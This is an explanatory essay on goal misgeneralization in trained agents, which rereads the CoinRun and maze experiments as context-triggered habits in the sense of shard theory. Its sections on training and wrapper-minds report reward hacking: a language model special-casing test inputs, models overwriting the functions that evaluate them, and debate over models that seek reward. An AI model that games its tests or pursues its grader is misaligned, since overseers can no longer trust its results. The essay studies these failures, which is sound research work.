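# Goal misgeneralization experiments reread as context-triggered heuristics, and whether the failures could have been found earlier

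## What the agents did, and two ways of describing it

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI agent keeps its skill in conditions it never met in training, but acts as if it were pursuing something other than what its training rewarded. AI safety researchers study it because a system that skilfully does the wrong thing can do more harm than one that breaks down. The best-known case is a small neural network that plays a video game. Most researchers who discuss this network describe it as having learned a wrong objective. Another description, associated with a research programme called shard theory, is that it learned several habits, each triggered by features of the situation. The choice between these descriptions bears on whether anyone could have found the failure before the conditions changed.

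CoinRun is a simple platform game built for research. According to OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, each level has a single coin at its end, which is the only source of reward, and obstacles that kill the character on contact. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on such levels. The agent started on the left, the coin was always at the right-hand end next to a wall, and reaching it earned 10 points. The researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still got past enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Their companion website of the same name has videos of an agent that dodges monsters all the way to the end, where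 time runs out and it scores zero.

Langosco and colleagues trained their agent by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a network so that actions that led to more reward become more probable. The result is a policy, a rule that turns what the agent observes (here, the pixels on the screen) into probabilities of actions. Two outputs share one image-processing network. The actor selects the actions, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come, which the algorithm uses to improve the actor. The network has no memory and receives one frame at a time, so whatever switches its behaviour must be visible on the screen at that moment.

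The levels are procedurally generated, meaning that a program creates them. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) presents a suite of 16 games that includes the version of CoinRun used here. The program varies the layout, the artwork, and where and when things appear, to stop agents from memorizing levels. OpenAI had found substantial overfitting with fewer than 4,000 training levels, and some even with 16,000. Langosco and colleagues used 100,000, which is plenty for learning to jump and dodge in levels the agent has never seen, but the coin was in the same relative place in all of them.

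Moving the coin is an example of distribution shift, a change in the kinds of situation an agent meets between training and later use. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a precise version. Take an intended goal, which is what the training reward actually pays for, and a proxy, something that went together with it in training. A level θ is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal:

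argmax V_proxy(π; θ) ⊆ argmax V_intended(π; θ)

where V is the expected reward of policy π in that level, with later rewards discounted. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the intended goal. The dangerous shift goes from a training set with a share α of distinguishing levels, close to zero, to a deployment set with a share β, close to one. In the CoinRun experiment α was zero. No training level ever cost the agent anything for running right.

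The other relevant agent is a mouse that looks for cheese in randomly generated mazes. In the basic version, Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the top-right corner during training, and when they later put it elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They also trained versions in which the cheese appeared at random within a region around that corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) analyzed the internals of one of these, trained with a region of 5×5 squares. When the cheese can appear anywhere in the maze, this mouse sometimes fetches it and sometimes passes it by on the way to the top right.

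The usual account is harder to apply to the maze agent because the cheese could be anywhere in the 5×5 region during training. A mouse that always ran to the corner square and stopped would have missed the cheese in many of its training mazes. So, unlike "go right" in CoinRun, "go to the corner" does not earn full reward in training.

### What the definition requires

Langosco and colleagues call the training reward R the intended objective. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in a changed environment earns little of R because it goes on acting capably yet appears to optimize a different reward R′, its behavioural objective. The formal version compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in one episode. One explanation treats the system as an agent with some reward function, the other as a "device", a fixed rule from observations to actions:

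p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over reward functions R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over devices d

Here η is each candidate's weight before anyone looks at the behaviour. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward is low and p_agent is larger than p_device on average over its trajectories.

They tested this on a 20×20 grid. The method assigned a probability of 0.9999 of being agent-like to paths that led efficiently to the goal's former location, and about 0.07 to paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorized route. Both classifications are right, but the paths came from a script rather than a trained network, and Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. For CoinRun, the judgement that the agent is "pursuing" something rests on observing its behaviour.

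The formula scores each trajectory separately, so R′ may differ from one level to the next, and the definition doesn't require a single wrong objective. A policy that headed for the coin in some levels and the wall in others could still count as goal-directed in all of them, and it would satisfy the definition if its total reward were low enough.

Langosco and colleagues use "goal" to refer to goal-directed behaviour, and state that their work neither demonstrates nor addresses mesa-optimization, in which a trained network itself runs an optimization process with its own objective. Shah and colleagues go further and do not require the model to have an internal representation of the goal or a "desire" to pursue it. They consider a model's behaviour consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing that task well in a given setting, and several goals may fit the same behaviour. For a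 failure to count as goal misgeneralization, they require the model to be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. If the CoinRun agent could not reach the moved coin, its failure would be one of capability.

Later summaries tend to use narrower wording. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, describe goal misgeneralization as competent behaviour "toward the wrong objective", in the singular. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes it to a model drawing incorrect general lessons from its training data, and describes the CoinRun agent as navigating to the coin's original location. Langosco and colleagues themselves settle on "move right", after considering "move to the wall". Moving right, moving to the wall and moving to the coin's original location are three different objectives, but no one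 could tell them apart by watching the agent on the training levels.

### One wrong objective, or several heuristics

Under the single-objective description, the agent pursues the same target, or follows the same ranking of targets, in every context. Its surroundings matter only because they affect how well it can achieve that objective.

In the maze, suppose the mouse values the cheese at a and the corner at b, and can have only one of them. Training discounted future reward by a factor γ of 0.999 per step, so cheese that is n steps away is worth aγⁿ and a corner m steps away is worth bγᵐ. The mouse should take the cheese whenever aγⁿ is larger than bγᵐ. This comparison depends on the length of each path, including detours around walls, and not on the straight-line distance to the cheese on the screen. At this discount, 20 extra steps reduce the value by only about 2%, so even path length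 should matter little unless a and b are nearly equal. The team's earlier online post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, describes this as the naive guess, in which a "classic" reinforcement learning agent cares only about path distance.

An agent that goes for the cheese in one maze and the corner in another could still have a single objective, because an objective can have two parts. But a single objective makes it hard to explain a choice that flips when n and m stay the same.

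Brown and Young offer a looser standard that allows for noisy choices. They give every object a score, and the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores, through the logistic function. The odds then multiply, so an agent that picks A over B three times as often as the reverse, and B over C twice as often, should pick A over C six times as often, or in about 86% of cases. If the choices violate this badly, no single ranking describes them.

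The other description is that training gives the agent several context-triggered heuristics. Each is a learned tendency to act in a certain way, and is active only, or more strongly, when the situation has certain features. Shard theory calls such an influence a shard. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner first proposed the idea for people. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarizes their view that human values are influences on decisions, formed by rewarding events and activated by context. For example, a friend's smile is rewarding, so it strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the thought of spending time with that friend. The Alignment Forum's entry on *shard theory* extends the term to artificial networks, where a shard is a computation that steers behaviour when the context activates it.

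*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes similar behaviour within ordinary reinforcement learning, without relying on shard theory. It gives the example of someone who gets into the car on a Sunday to buy groceries and drives towards work. In its experiment, an agent in a T-shaped maze sees a green or purple signal at the start and must reach the goal of that colour at the far end. Once the agent has settled on a separate path for each colour, it no longer needs to remember the signal and can act on its position alone. When Suau and colleagues added a patch of ice that pushed the agent from one path onto the other, its reward dropped because it could no longer choose the correct goal. It is hard to attribute this failure to a wrong objective, since the rule "from this square, go up" fits the agent's behaviour better than either "reach the green goal" or "reach the purple goal".

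In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues built the misleading correlation into the levels, whereas the T-maze agent created it by always taking the same routes. The contrast between shortcut reward functions and shortcut policies still applies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues draw it in one sentence, where they note that work on goal misgeneralization emphasizes the first and cite Suau's work for the second.

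If the heuristics description is right, an agent's target will change with features that are irrelevant to any single plausible objective. Suppose two mazes have the same path lengths to the cheese and to the corner, but the cheese is just across a wall from the mouse in one and far across the screen in the other. A mouse with one objective would make the same choice in both, but a mouse that tends to seek cheese when it looks close might not. Mini and colleagues later measured the effect of this visual closeness.

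Both descriptions can be made to fit any behaviour, and then they predict nothing. Every policy maximizes some reward function, such as one that gives one point for the action the policy would take and zero for any other. "Get the cheese, but only if it looks close" can likewise be called a single objective. A long enough list of triggers will also fit any behaviour. So comparing the two descriptions is only meaningful if the objective stays simple and the triggers are written down before the test. Shard theory proposes looking for the triggers in the circumstances under which reward arrived during training.

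In CoinRun the two descriptions largely coincide. "Always go right" can be an objective, with reward for every step of progress, or a heuristic, "move right, and jump if something is in the way", whose trigger is present in every level anyone has tried. A heuristic that is always active makes the same predictions as an objective. So CoinRun, the most famous example of goal misgeneralization, does little to decide between the two descriptions when taken at face value, and the less tidy 5×5 maze agent matters much more.

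Replacing one goal with two is not enough either, because in some mazes the mouse reaches neither the cheese nor the top-right corner. The maze post reports that the researchers had expected to find a cheese goal and a top-right goal, and for a while dismissed mazes that fitted neither as exceptions, which they later came to regard as a mistake.

### Three meanings of "before the shift"

Whether someone could have found these failures earlier depends on what they were allowed to do.

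The easiest option is to watch the agent on levels from the same generator used in training and record where it goes, how often it succeeds and which routes it takes. In CoinRun, the agent's final position seems useless for telling whether it heads for the coin or just runs right, since both behaviors lead to the same place and the same score. The final position can be more informative in the 5×5 maze, where the corner and the cheese are often a few squares apart.

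An experimenter can also inspect the network on training levels alone, by examining its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an observation), the critic's estimates, or which pixels influence them. This rules out edited levels. Erasing the coin from a screenshot, or dragging the cheese across the maze to see which activations follow it, creates a new level, even if the agent never takes a step in it.

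The remaining option is to test on new levels before deployment, which the developer can build by changing the generator. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that distinguishing levels can be obtained once someone or something identifies them, though they don't assume that anyone knows the proxy in advance. Their approach cannot work if every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing. For Shah and colleagues, the difficulty is that training always holds many features fixed, and developers have to guess which of them will later vary.

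By this last standard, Langosco and colleagues found the CoinRun failure before deployment, since nobody ever deployed the agent. They created the shift themselves with a small change to the level generator, but they moved the coin because they already suspected that its position mattered. The harder test is whether a developer without that suspicion would have had any reason to move it.

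## The argument from how reward training changes a network

A developer who had never seen the CoinRun agent play might still have had a reason to move the coin, because the training algorithm is public and anyone can work out on paper what it does to a network. Shard theory starts from that calculation, and Turner (2022) gives the main version of it in *Reward is not the optimization target*. The essay is part of the Alignment Forum's *shard theory* sequence, which Turner wrote with Quintin Pope, Charles Foster and Logan Smith.

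Turner argues that reward is a signal the training algorithm uses to change the network, and objects to describing it as the thing a trained agent wants. The agent need not represent reward at all. Turner imagines a person who trains an AI by pressing a button each time it puts trash in a can. When the person presses the button, the network is processing trash and cans, so the update strengthens rules like "if the trash detector fires near the centre of view, grab". The update doesn't create a desire for the button, because the button played no part in the AI's decisions.

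Turner accepts the natural reply that training still selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but points out that it selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. In CoinRun, it also selects for reaching the right-hand end. The argument therefore gives a reason to worry about the coin before anyone moves it, but it gives the same reason to worry about the wall, the coin's colour and everything else that stayed constant. It doesn't rank these features, which would require the update rule itself.

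### The policy-gradient formula

The aim of reinforcement learning, as *Just Ask for Generalization* (2021) sets it out, is to maximize the total reward of an episode, averaged over starting states. Policy-gradient methods work towards this by adjusting the network's weights. In its simplest form the adjustment is

Δθ = α Σ A_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t), summed over the steps t of an episode

Here θ is all the network's weights, and Δθ is the change to them. At step t the agent observes s_t and takes action a_t, to which the policy gave probability π_θ(a_t | s_t). The gradient ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) gives the direction and relative strength of the push on each weight that would make that action more probable in that situation. The advantage A_t is how much better things went after the action than the critic had predicted. A positive advantage makes the action more probable, and a negative one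 makes it less probable. The learning rate α sets the size of the step. Practical algorithms such as PPO also limit how far one update can go, but they build on the same rule.

The coin affects this update by contributing to A_t, a single number per step, and by being part of the picture s_t whenever it is on the screen. A positive A_t after a move to the right raises every weight that would have made "right" more probable in that frame, whether the weight responds to the coin, to the wall or to no specific feature. A weight that has no influence in that frame has a gradient of zero and doesn't change. This is how a learned tendency comes to depend on context. Shard theory holds that what CHAI calls credit assignment has the same effect in people.

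The original essay put this more strongly, saying that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. Turner withdrew that wording in November 2022 as untrue in general, and now says that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. The earlier wording fails because the gradient in the formula depends on what would make the action more probable, not on what caused it. If an untrained agent steps right by chance, it had no computation in favour of going right, but the update creates one. A note from 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient training, in which the algorithm doesn't learn to predict how its actions will affect the environment. The CoinRun agent was trained this way.

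### A network with two weights

The following illustration uses invented numbers and shrinks the network to two weights. The agent can go right or left, and its score for "right" is

z = b + w·c

where c is +1 if the coin is visible to the right, −1 if it is visible to the left and 0 if it is out of sight. The probability of going right is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The weight b is a habit of going right that is active everywhere, and w is a habit of moving towards the coin that is active only when the coin is on the screen. Both start at zero.

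In training the coin is always to the right. Assume that going right is better than going left by the same amount d at every step. The formula then gives average updates of

Δb = α·d·p(1 − p) and Δw = c·Δb

Both weights rise by the same amount when the coin is visible, and only b changes when it is out of sight. If the coin is visible in 20% of training steps, b is updated at every step and w at one step in five. The total update to b is slightly more than five times the update to w, because p(1 − p) shrinks as the agent becomes more likely to go right, and it is most likely to go right when the coin is visible and both weights push it that way. So b stays at least five times as large as w.

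When the coin is on the left, the score is b − w, which is still at least four-fifths of b, so the agent usually goes right. If b = 3, w is at most 0.6, so the agent goes right at least 92% of the time when it sees the coin on the left, compared with 95% when it sees no coin.

This agent learned to seek the coin, since w is positive, but its habit of moving right is stronger. An agent whose only objective was to move right would do so with the same probability wherever the coin was. The difference between 95% and 92% would be hard to notice from where the agent ends up, but easy to see in its action probabilities.

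A developer could even predict the failure without moving the coin. The log-odds of going right are b in training frames without a coin and b + w in frames with one, and from these two numbers the developer can calculate b − w, the log-odds when the coin is on the left. This works only because the illustration assumes that a coin on the left has exactly the opposite effect to a coin on the right, which is never tested in training. A real network has far more than two weights and could react to a coin on the left in some other way or not at all.

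If a few training levels have the coin on the left, c is −1 in the frames that show it there and going left is better by d, so b falls by α·d·p(1 − p) and w rises by the same amount. Training therefore strengthens the coin-seeking habit in both kinds of level, but weakens the habit of going right when the coin is on the left. The effect is small at first. If 2% of steps show the coin on the left, 18% show it on the right and 80% show no coin, b initially grows 4.8 times as fast as w, instead of 5 times. Later, as the agent becomes nearly certain in the ordinary levels, the updates there shrink, and the levels it still gets wrong account for more of the remaining learning.

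But the agent has to try going left to learn from these levels. At a score of 4 it does so in 1.8% of steps, and p(1 − p) is about 14 times smaller than at the start of training. It also gets no reward until it reaches the coin. If that takes five consecutive steps left, an untrained agent succeeds once in 32 attempts, and an agent with a score of 4 about twice in a billion. If it never reaches the coin, the critic learns to predict no reward on such levels, the advantage shrinks towards zero and the agent stops learning from them. The same levels should therefore help more if they are mixed in from the start than if they are added at the end. In the real CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels already helped.

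Turner's essay makes this point more generally. Theorems that guarantee reinforcement learning will find the best policy for the reward assume that the agent explores enough to discover what every option leads to. Turner's example is a person who has never tried a drug that would be extremely rewarding. The reward can't shape their behaviour until they take it.

### An experiment on what training reinforces

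Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which offers another way to study whether training strengthens more than the outcome it rewards. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems that each came with several test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass the wrong test only by special-casing that test's input, and the researchers counted any program that did so as a hack.

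They first generated answers under a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's request) that urged the model to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing. The model hacked 28% of the time. They then sampled ten answers per problem, used a second language model to help select honest ones, and checked those by hand, which caught two or three hacks the second model had missed. This left 146 honest training examples. They trained one copy of the model on these answers with the hack-encouraging prompt in place, and another with that prompt deleted, as if the model had written them in response to the user's request alone.

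On new problems of the same kind, the copy that kept the prompt hacked less than before. The copy that trained without it hacked significantly more than the original model, even though it had never seen a dishonest solution in training. It hacked nearly as often as a model trained in the ordinary way only on hacks.

The likely explanation is that rewarding the honest answers also taught the model to think about the tests, which often came up in the reasoning before those answers. The model mentioned a test case in half of the reasoning texts, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and noticed that one of the tests was wrong in 20%. When the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same examples, hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high rates. In every model, though, deleting the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it.

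Turner counts this as a success for the idea that reward reinforces the computations behind an action. He says the idea prompted the experiment, although it hadn't yielded a precise prediction. One commenter on the post distinguishes the claim that training on an answer reinforces the written reasoning that led to it from the claim that training reinforces the hidden computation that produced the output, when the gradient could just as well strengthen some easier way of producing the same words. The experiment supports the first claim, but this is not very surprising, because the model's reasoning was part of the text it trained on. The CoinRun agent produces no written reasoning, so shard theory's account of it depends on something closer to the second claim.

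Training on the code alone, without the reasoning, would have helped separate the two. One commenter guessed that most of the effect would vanish, and Azarbal agreed that the comparison would be valuable. The rise in hacking also depended on switching the prompt between generation and training, and CoinRun has no counterpart to that switch. The copy that kept its prompt is closer to ordinary reward training, and rewarding honest outcomes worked as intended in that copy.

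The role of context has better support. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) reversed the technique in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*. They generated answers under prompts that discouraged misbehaviour, then trained on those answers paired with prompts that permitted it. The resulting models were less sycophantic, and they less often special-cased code or overwrote the functions that evaluated them. What a model learns from a response evidently depends on the context it is paired with in training, as well as on whether the response was good.

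### A general goal instead of many habits

The main argument against expecting a bundle of habits comes from a dispute over "wrapper-minds", agents in which one fixed goal directs every ability. *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (nostalgebraist, 2022) argues against treating such agents as the natural form of advanced intelligence, and compares human abilities to general tools that can serve many goals. *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* replies that training pushes agents towards becoming wrapper-minds anyway.

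The post grants that a calculator needs no goal, and that in moderately complex environments a set of heuristics can approximate the rewarded goal, R, well and run faster than explicit planning. But it argues that if training covers a huge variety of environments, some of them completely new to the agent, whatever proxy the heuristics add up to will differ from R in some environment. The agent will do badly there, and training will correct it. Only an agent that explicitly represents R and pursues it will need no correction in any environment. Some environments will also leave the agent with so few resources that it can succeed only by using all of them to pursue R, so training will remove its other goals too, and the most distracting ones fastest.

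In the comments on the post, its author adds an argument from limited memory. A network that faces too many environments to store a heuristic for each has to produce new heuristics on the spot. The mechanism that produces them needs a target, and training will improve that mechanism only when those heuristics serve R.

The two-weight network shows that shard theory is compatible with part of this argument. Levels with the coin on the left are the kind of variety the post describes, and they weaken "go right" and strengthen coin-seeking. The disagreement is about where the process ends. One critic answers that the argument conflates how an agent is organized with what it pursues. An agent with a single goal could have the wrong one, and if it were clever enough to do well in training anyway, its rewards would not distinguish it from an agent that pursued R. The same critic calls the claim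 close to a tautology, since its defenders can dismiss any counterexample by saying that the training wasn't varied enough. The post's author concedes that perfect variety is an idealization, but holds that real training moves toward it.

Another reply in the same discussion gives an example that could have come from CoinRun, in which a network can learn the rule "if the circle detector fires, make moving right more likely" and earn reward by acting on round things without consulting any internal copy of R. With enough left-coin levels, the two-weight network ends up with w larger than b and both positive. It goes to the coin whenever it sees one, and otherwise goes right until one appears. The network has only these two habits, though anyone watching would say it was looking for the coin. Good behaviour across varied levels is therefore weak evidence for a general goal-pursuing process inside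 the network.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised a related objection in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that if an agent understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should come to favour it. Steven Byrnes answered that an agent which first learned to like the task might then avoid the experiences that would teach it to prefer reward. Christiano thought that this would require the reward to match the task almost perfectly, which is a very strong condition. The question remains open for language models. On its alignment blog, OpenAI lists the reward process itself among the proxies a model may learn to pursue, and uses the term reward-seeking for a model that represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

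None of this predicts a single objective for the CoinRun agent. A small network that plays one game, with the coin always in the same place, is very different from the agents that *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* describes. The post also accepts bundles of heuristics as a real stage in an agent's development. Researchers disagree, however, about which description fits the 5×5 maze agent, which was trained with the cheese in slightly varying positions.

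### How much of this is new

Some readers complain that shard theory mostly restates how policy gradients work. Chris van Merwijk co-authored *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which prompted much of the discussion of mesa-optimization, and commented that the paper already contained the basic point of Turner's essay. He argued that its account of deceptive AI only makes sense if training reinforces computations that already exist in the model. Turner replied that the paper nevertheless calls reward functions "objectives", which encourages people to treat reward as a description of what the agent will want. Van Merwijk considered that a matter of terminology.

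The argument came up again in the comments on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. One commenter said that the good parts of shard theory amount to explaining policy gradients to the AI safety community, but that the community needed the explanation. Another pointed out that people had discussed agents that earn reward for the wrong reasons long before 2022. A third said the coding model's case was different, because the bad behaviour in those older stories earns reward during training, whereas thinking about hacks did not help the model produce honest solutions.

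I'd be wrong to settle this by looking at the formula, which both sides accept.

The formula does not determine how far early habits persist or how messy the result is. The commenter who stressed the older work thinks shard theory's real contribution is its answers to these two questions. The theory predicts that training is path-dependent, so that what an agent learns first shapes what it learns later, and that it produces messy heuristics rather than a clean goal. The rival view is that training is biased towards simple policies and will find much the same one whatever happens along the way. Agents trained on the same levels from different random starting weights should end up with different habits if path dependence is strong, and with mostly the same habits if the bias towards simplicity is stronger.

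## Behavioural tests on changed levels

The update rule does not specify how strong each habit becomes, so researchers ran trained agents on levels that were not in training and counted the outcomes. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) published the first of the CoinRun tests in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The better-known 2022 paper is a revision of that paper.

### Moving the coin

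When Koch and colleagues moved the coin, they counted two kinds of failure separately. They called it a failure of capability if the agent died or got stuck, and a failure of objective if it reached the end of the level without the coin.

In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues illustrate a capability failure with a version of CoinRun in which they altered the contrast of the picture. The change corrupts what the agent sees, and the agent plays badly.

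An agent that runs right will collect some coins by accident, so the team measured a baseline miss rate with an invisible coin, which an agent can only collect by bumping into it. The trained agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often than an agent blind to the coin would have, so the usual summary, that the agent ignores the coin, is slightly too strong.

The team then trained more agents, with the coin in a random place 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the time. Agents that trained with more random coins ran past the coin to the end less often. Most of the improvement came with the first 2%, which cut these failures to about a third, by one reader's estimate from the published chart. But agents also died or got stuck more often, so some of the improvement may just be agents failing before they could run past the coin.

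Shah and colleagues avoided this problem in their replication by measuring reward, which an agent gets only if it reaches the coin. They tested each trained agent for 1,000 episodes and averaged the results over ten training runs from different random starts. Their level generator chose the coin's horizontal position in steps of 10% of the level's length, then dropped the coin until it landed on something solid. Agents trained with the coin always at the very end scored badly when it could be anywhere, but agents trained with it at one of three positions in the last 20% of the level did well wherever it was.

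This result counts only against a strict version of the heuristics description, in which the triggers are very narrow. From coins in the last fifth of the level, the agents could have learned a narrow habit, such as looking for the coin once the end wall comes into view, and that habit would have failed in the middle of a level. They learned something broader, which could be the objective of getting the coin or a tendency to go to any coin on the screen.

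### Better survival, or a weak pull towards the coin

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the original training in *CoinRun* and compared the agent with a script that switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right. On 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% and the script in 55.50%.

The script's score is the more surprising of the two, because the script can't see the screen and still gets the coin in more than half of the levels. This makes the agent's score less impressive than it looks on its own. Armstrong and colleagues also tested ACE, a proprietary method from their company, Aligned AI. ACE recorded footage from 50 of the new levels, without receiving any reward there, and produced two candidate reward functions. A person could pick the right one by comparing two pictures. After more training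 on the chosen reward, the ACE agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The ordinary agent's score was only about 22% of the way from the script's score to that of the ACE agent, which does look for the coin.

Luck with the levels can't explain the extra 3.63 percentage points, since the sampling error on 50,000 levels is only about 0.2 points. Luck in training might, as the comparison seems to rest on a single trained agent. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent is just better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck. This is plausible, because a script that jumps at random often dies early and never reaches the later coins. But skill can also make the agent miss coins, since long leaps over obstacles will carry it over some coins too. The 3.63 points combine these effects, so they don't show whether the agent is also drawn to the coin, or how strongly.

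Armstrong and colleagues also saw the agent jump over the coin in one level, reach the end and keep jumping against the wall forever, with the coin in plain view behind it. An agent whose objective was to get the coin would not do this. The behaviour is weaker evidence against a coin-seeking habit. In training the coin was never behind the agent, so a habit of jumping for a coin ahead would not be triggered at the end wall.

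The invisible coin is a better control than the script because the same network plays in both conditions and is equally good at dodging. Shah and colleagues found almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or not, and concluded that their agent hit coins by chance. Koch and colleagues found a small difference. The results need not conflict, since Shah and colleagues used a different training algorithm and a network with memory. They could also easily have missed an effect of one percentage point, because 10,000 episodes leave a sampling error of about half a point in each condition, even before counting differences between training runs.

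An effect this small is expected under the heuristics description, since the coin-seeking habit in the two-weight network barely changed its behaviour. A pure objective of moving right would produce no effect. So the gap between agent and script probably reflects survival, while the gap Koch and colleagues found against the invisible coin is modest evidence for a weak coin habit. A sharper test would be to take a frame with the coin on a ledge ahead, erase the coin, and compare the agent's probability of jumping with and without it.

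### Keys, shields and a needless question

In Keys and Chests, a maze game that Koch and colleagues built on a suggestion by Matthew Barnett, the agent collects keys and uses one to open each chest. It earns reward only for opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although the delay could only reduce its discounted reward.

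Koch and colleagues describe this agent as having the simple objective of collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. That objective fits the hoarding, but it doesn't explain why the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the icons in the top right corner of the screen, which show the keys it already holds. A habit of moving towards anything that looks like a key explains both behaviours. This habit would seldom have reduced the agent's reward in training, because an agent that is short of keys presumably uses each one soon after finding it, so the corner stays nearly empty.

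A defender of the single objective can reply that the agent mistakes the icons for more keys, which would be an error of perception. That's a fair reply, and Koch and colleagues give no count of how often the agent chased the icons. I would still be inclined to

 prefer the habit, because it needs no separate story about the icons.

Monster Gridworld, another of Shah and colleagues' games, bears more directly on context. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it without a shield. A shield destroys the monster that hits it, so the best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once they are gone. The researchers trained an agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. After the monsters had gone, it kept collecting more shields and fewer apples than an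 agent trained on long episodes, but it didn't always put shields first. Shah and colleagues place it in the middle of a spectrum between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields when there are monsters". This middle position is what we would expect from a shield habit that weakens somewhat when no monster is in view, but not from a fixed ranking of shields over apples. However, the figures are averages over eight training runs and could hide differences between them.

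The last case involves Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Shah and colleagues put ten worked examples in its prompt, in which a computer requests the values of unknown letters and then evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Given new expressions with one or three unknowns, Gopher generally requested the missing values and then answered. Given 6 + 2, it requested the value of 6, then answered 8 once the user had supplied it. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), a blog post on the work, describes a model that always outputs at least one question before it answers.

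If Gopher had learned to value questions for their own sake, it should have asked extra ones when there were one or three unknowns too. The rule "if nobody has asked anything yet, ask" fits the results better, and its trigger is the state of the conversation. One commenter on *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post by the researchers, called the failure faulty pattern-matching and found it awkward to speak of goals here. But the case can't support shard theory's argument from training, because the examples were in the prompt and no reward changed the network's weights.

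Shah and colleagues also selected these cases, accepting an example only if they could name some non-trivial task at which the model did nearly optimally in the new setting. The post describes one idea they left out. They suspected that a language model that summarizes news might learn to state real-world facts, and would then make facts up when it summarized essays that had none. It sometimes did, but overall it seemed to be doing weird things with no clear goal. This filter favours failures that look like the pursuit of one goal, so messier failures could be much more common than the published examples suggest.

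### Agents and devices

The agent and device probabilities in the formal definition of goal misgeneralization come from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*.

In their experiments, a triangle moves up, down, left or right on a grid with four coloured balloons. Under the agent explanation, the triangle is trying to reach one of the balloons. For each balloon, a program works out the best moves from every square. It then models the triangle as making a best move with some probability and erring otherwise, and averages over the possible error rates. Under the device explanation, the triangle follows a table that gives an action for each combination of its last action and the contents of the cell in front of it. There are 24 combinations, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible tables. Each explanation starts with a probability of one half.

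The CoinRun team applied this to scripted paths on their 20×20 grid. For the path to the goal's old location, their table gives −log p_agent = 14.1 and −log p_device = 30. Taking these as natural logarithms, as Orseau and colleagues do, and with equal starting probabilities,

P(agent | τ) = e^(−14.1) / (e^(−14.1) + e^(−30)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−15.9)) ≈ 0.9999999

which the table lists as 0.9999. The agent explanation predicts this path about eight million times better than the device explanation. Even an observer who started at a thousand to one against agency would end up at 8,000 to one in favour.

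So the result here depends heavily on the lists of candidate goals and rules, and hardly at all on the even starting odds. The team's goals were all single target squares, including the square where the goal really was, so the list had no entry such as "the cheese if it looks close, otherwise the corner". The devices could detect only the cell in front of them, so a rule like "from this square, go up" was missing too. The calculation only compares the explanations on the lists, so it can't show that a better one is missing.

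Orseau and colleagues' own results show how much depends on these choices. A lower number means a better prediction:

| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning whenever a wall is in front | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Changing target midway, one goal per path | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| Changing target midway, goal may switch | 64.5 | 30.3 |

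The last two rows describe the same path, in which the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to another. If an agent must keep one goal for the whole path, the odds are about a trillion to one in favour of the device explanation. If the agent may occasionally switch goals, they are about 700 trillion to one in favour of the agent explanation. The dispute over heuristics is about this kind of change in direction partway, and the CoinRun team left goal switching out of their calculation.

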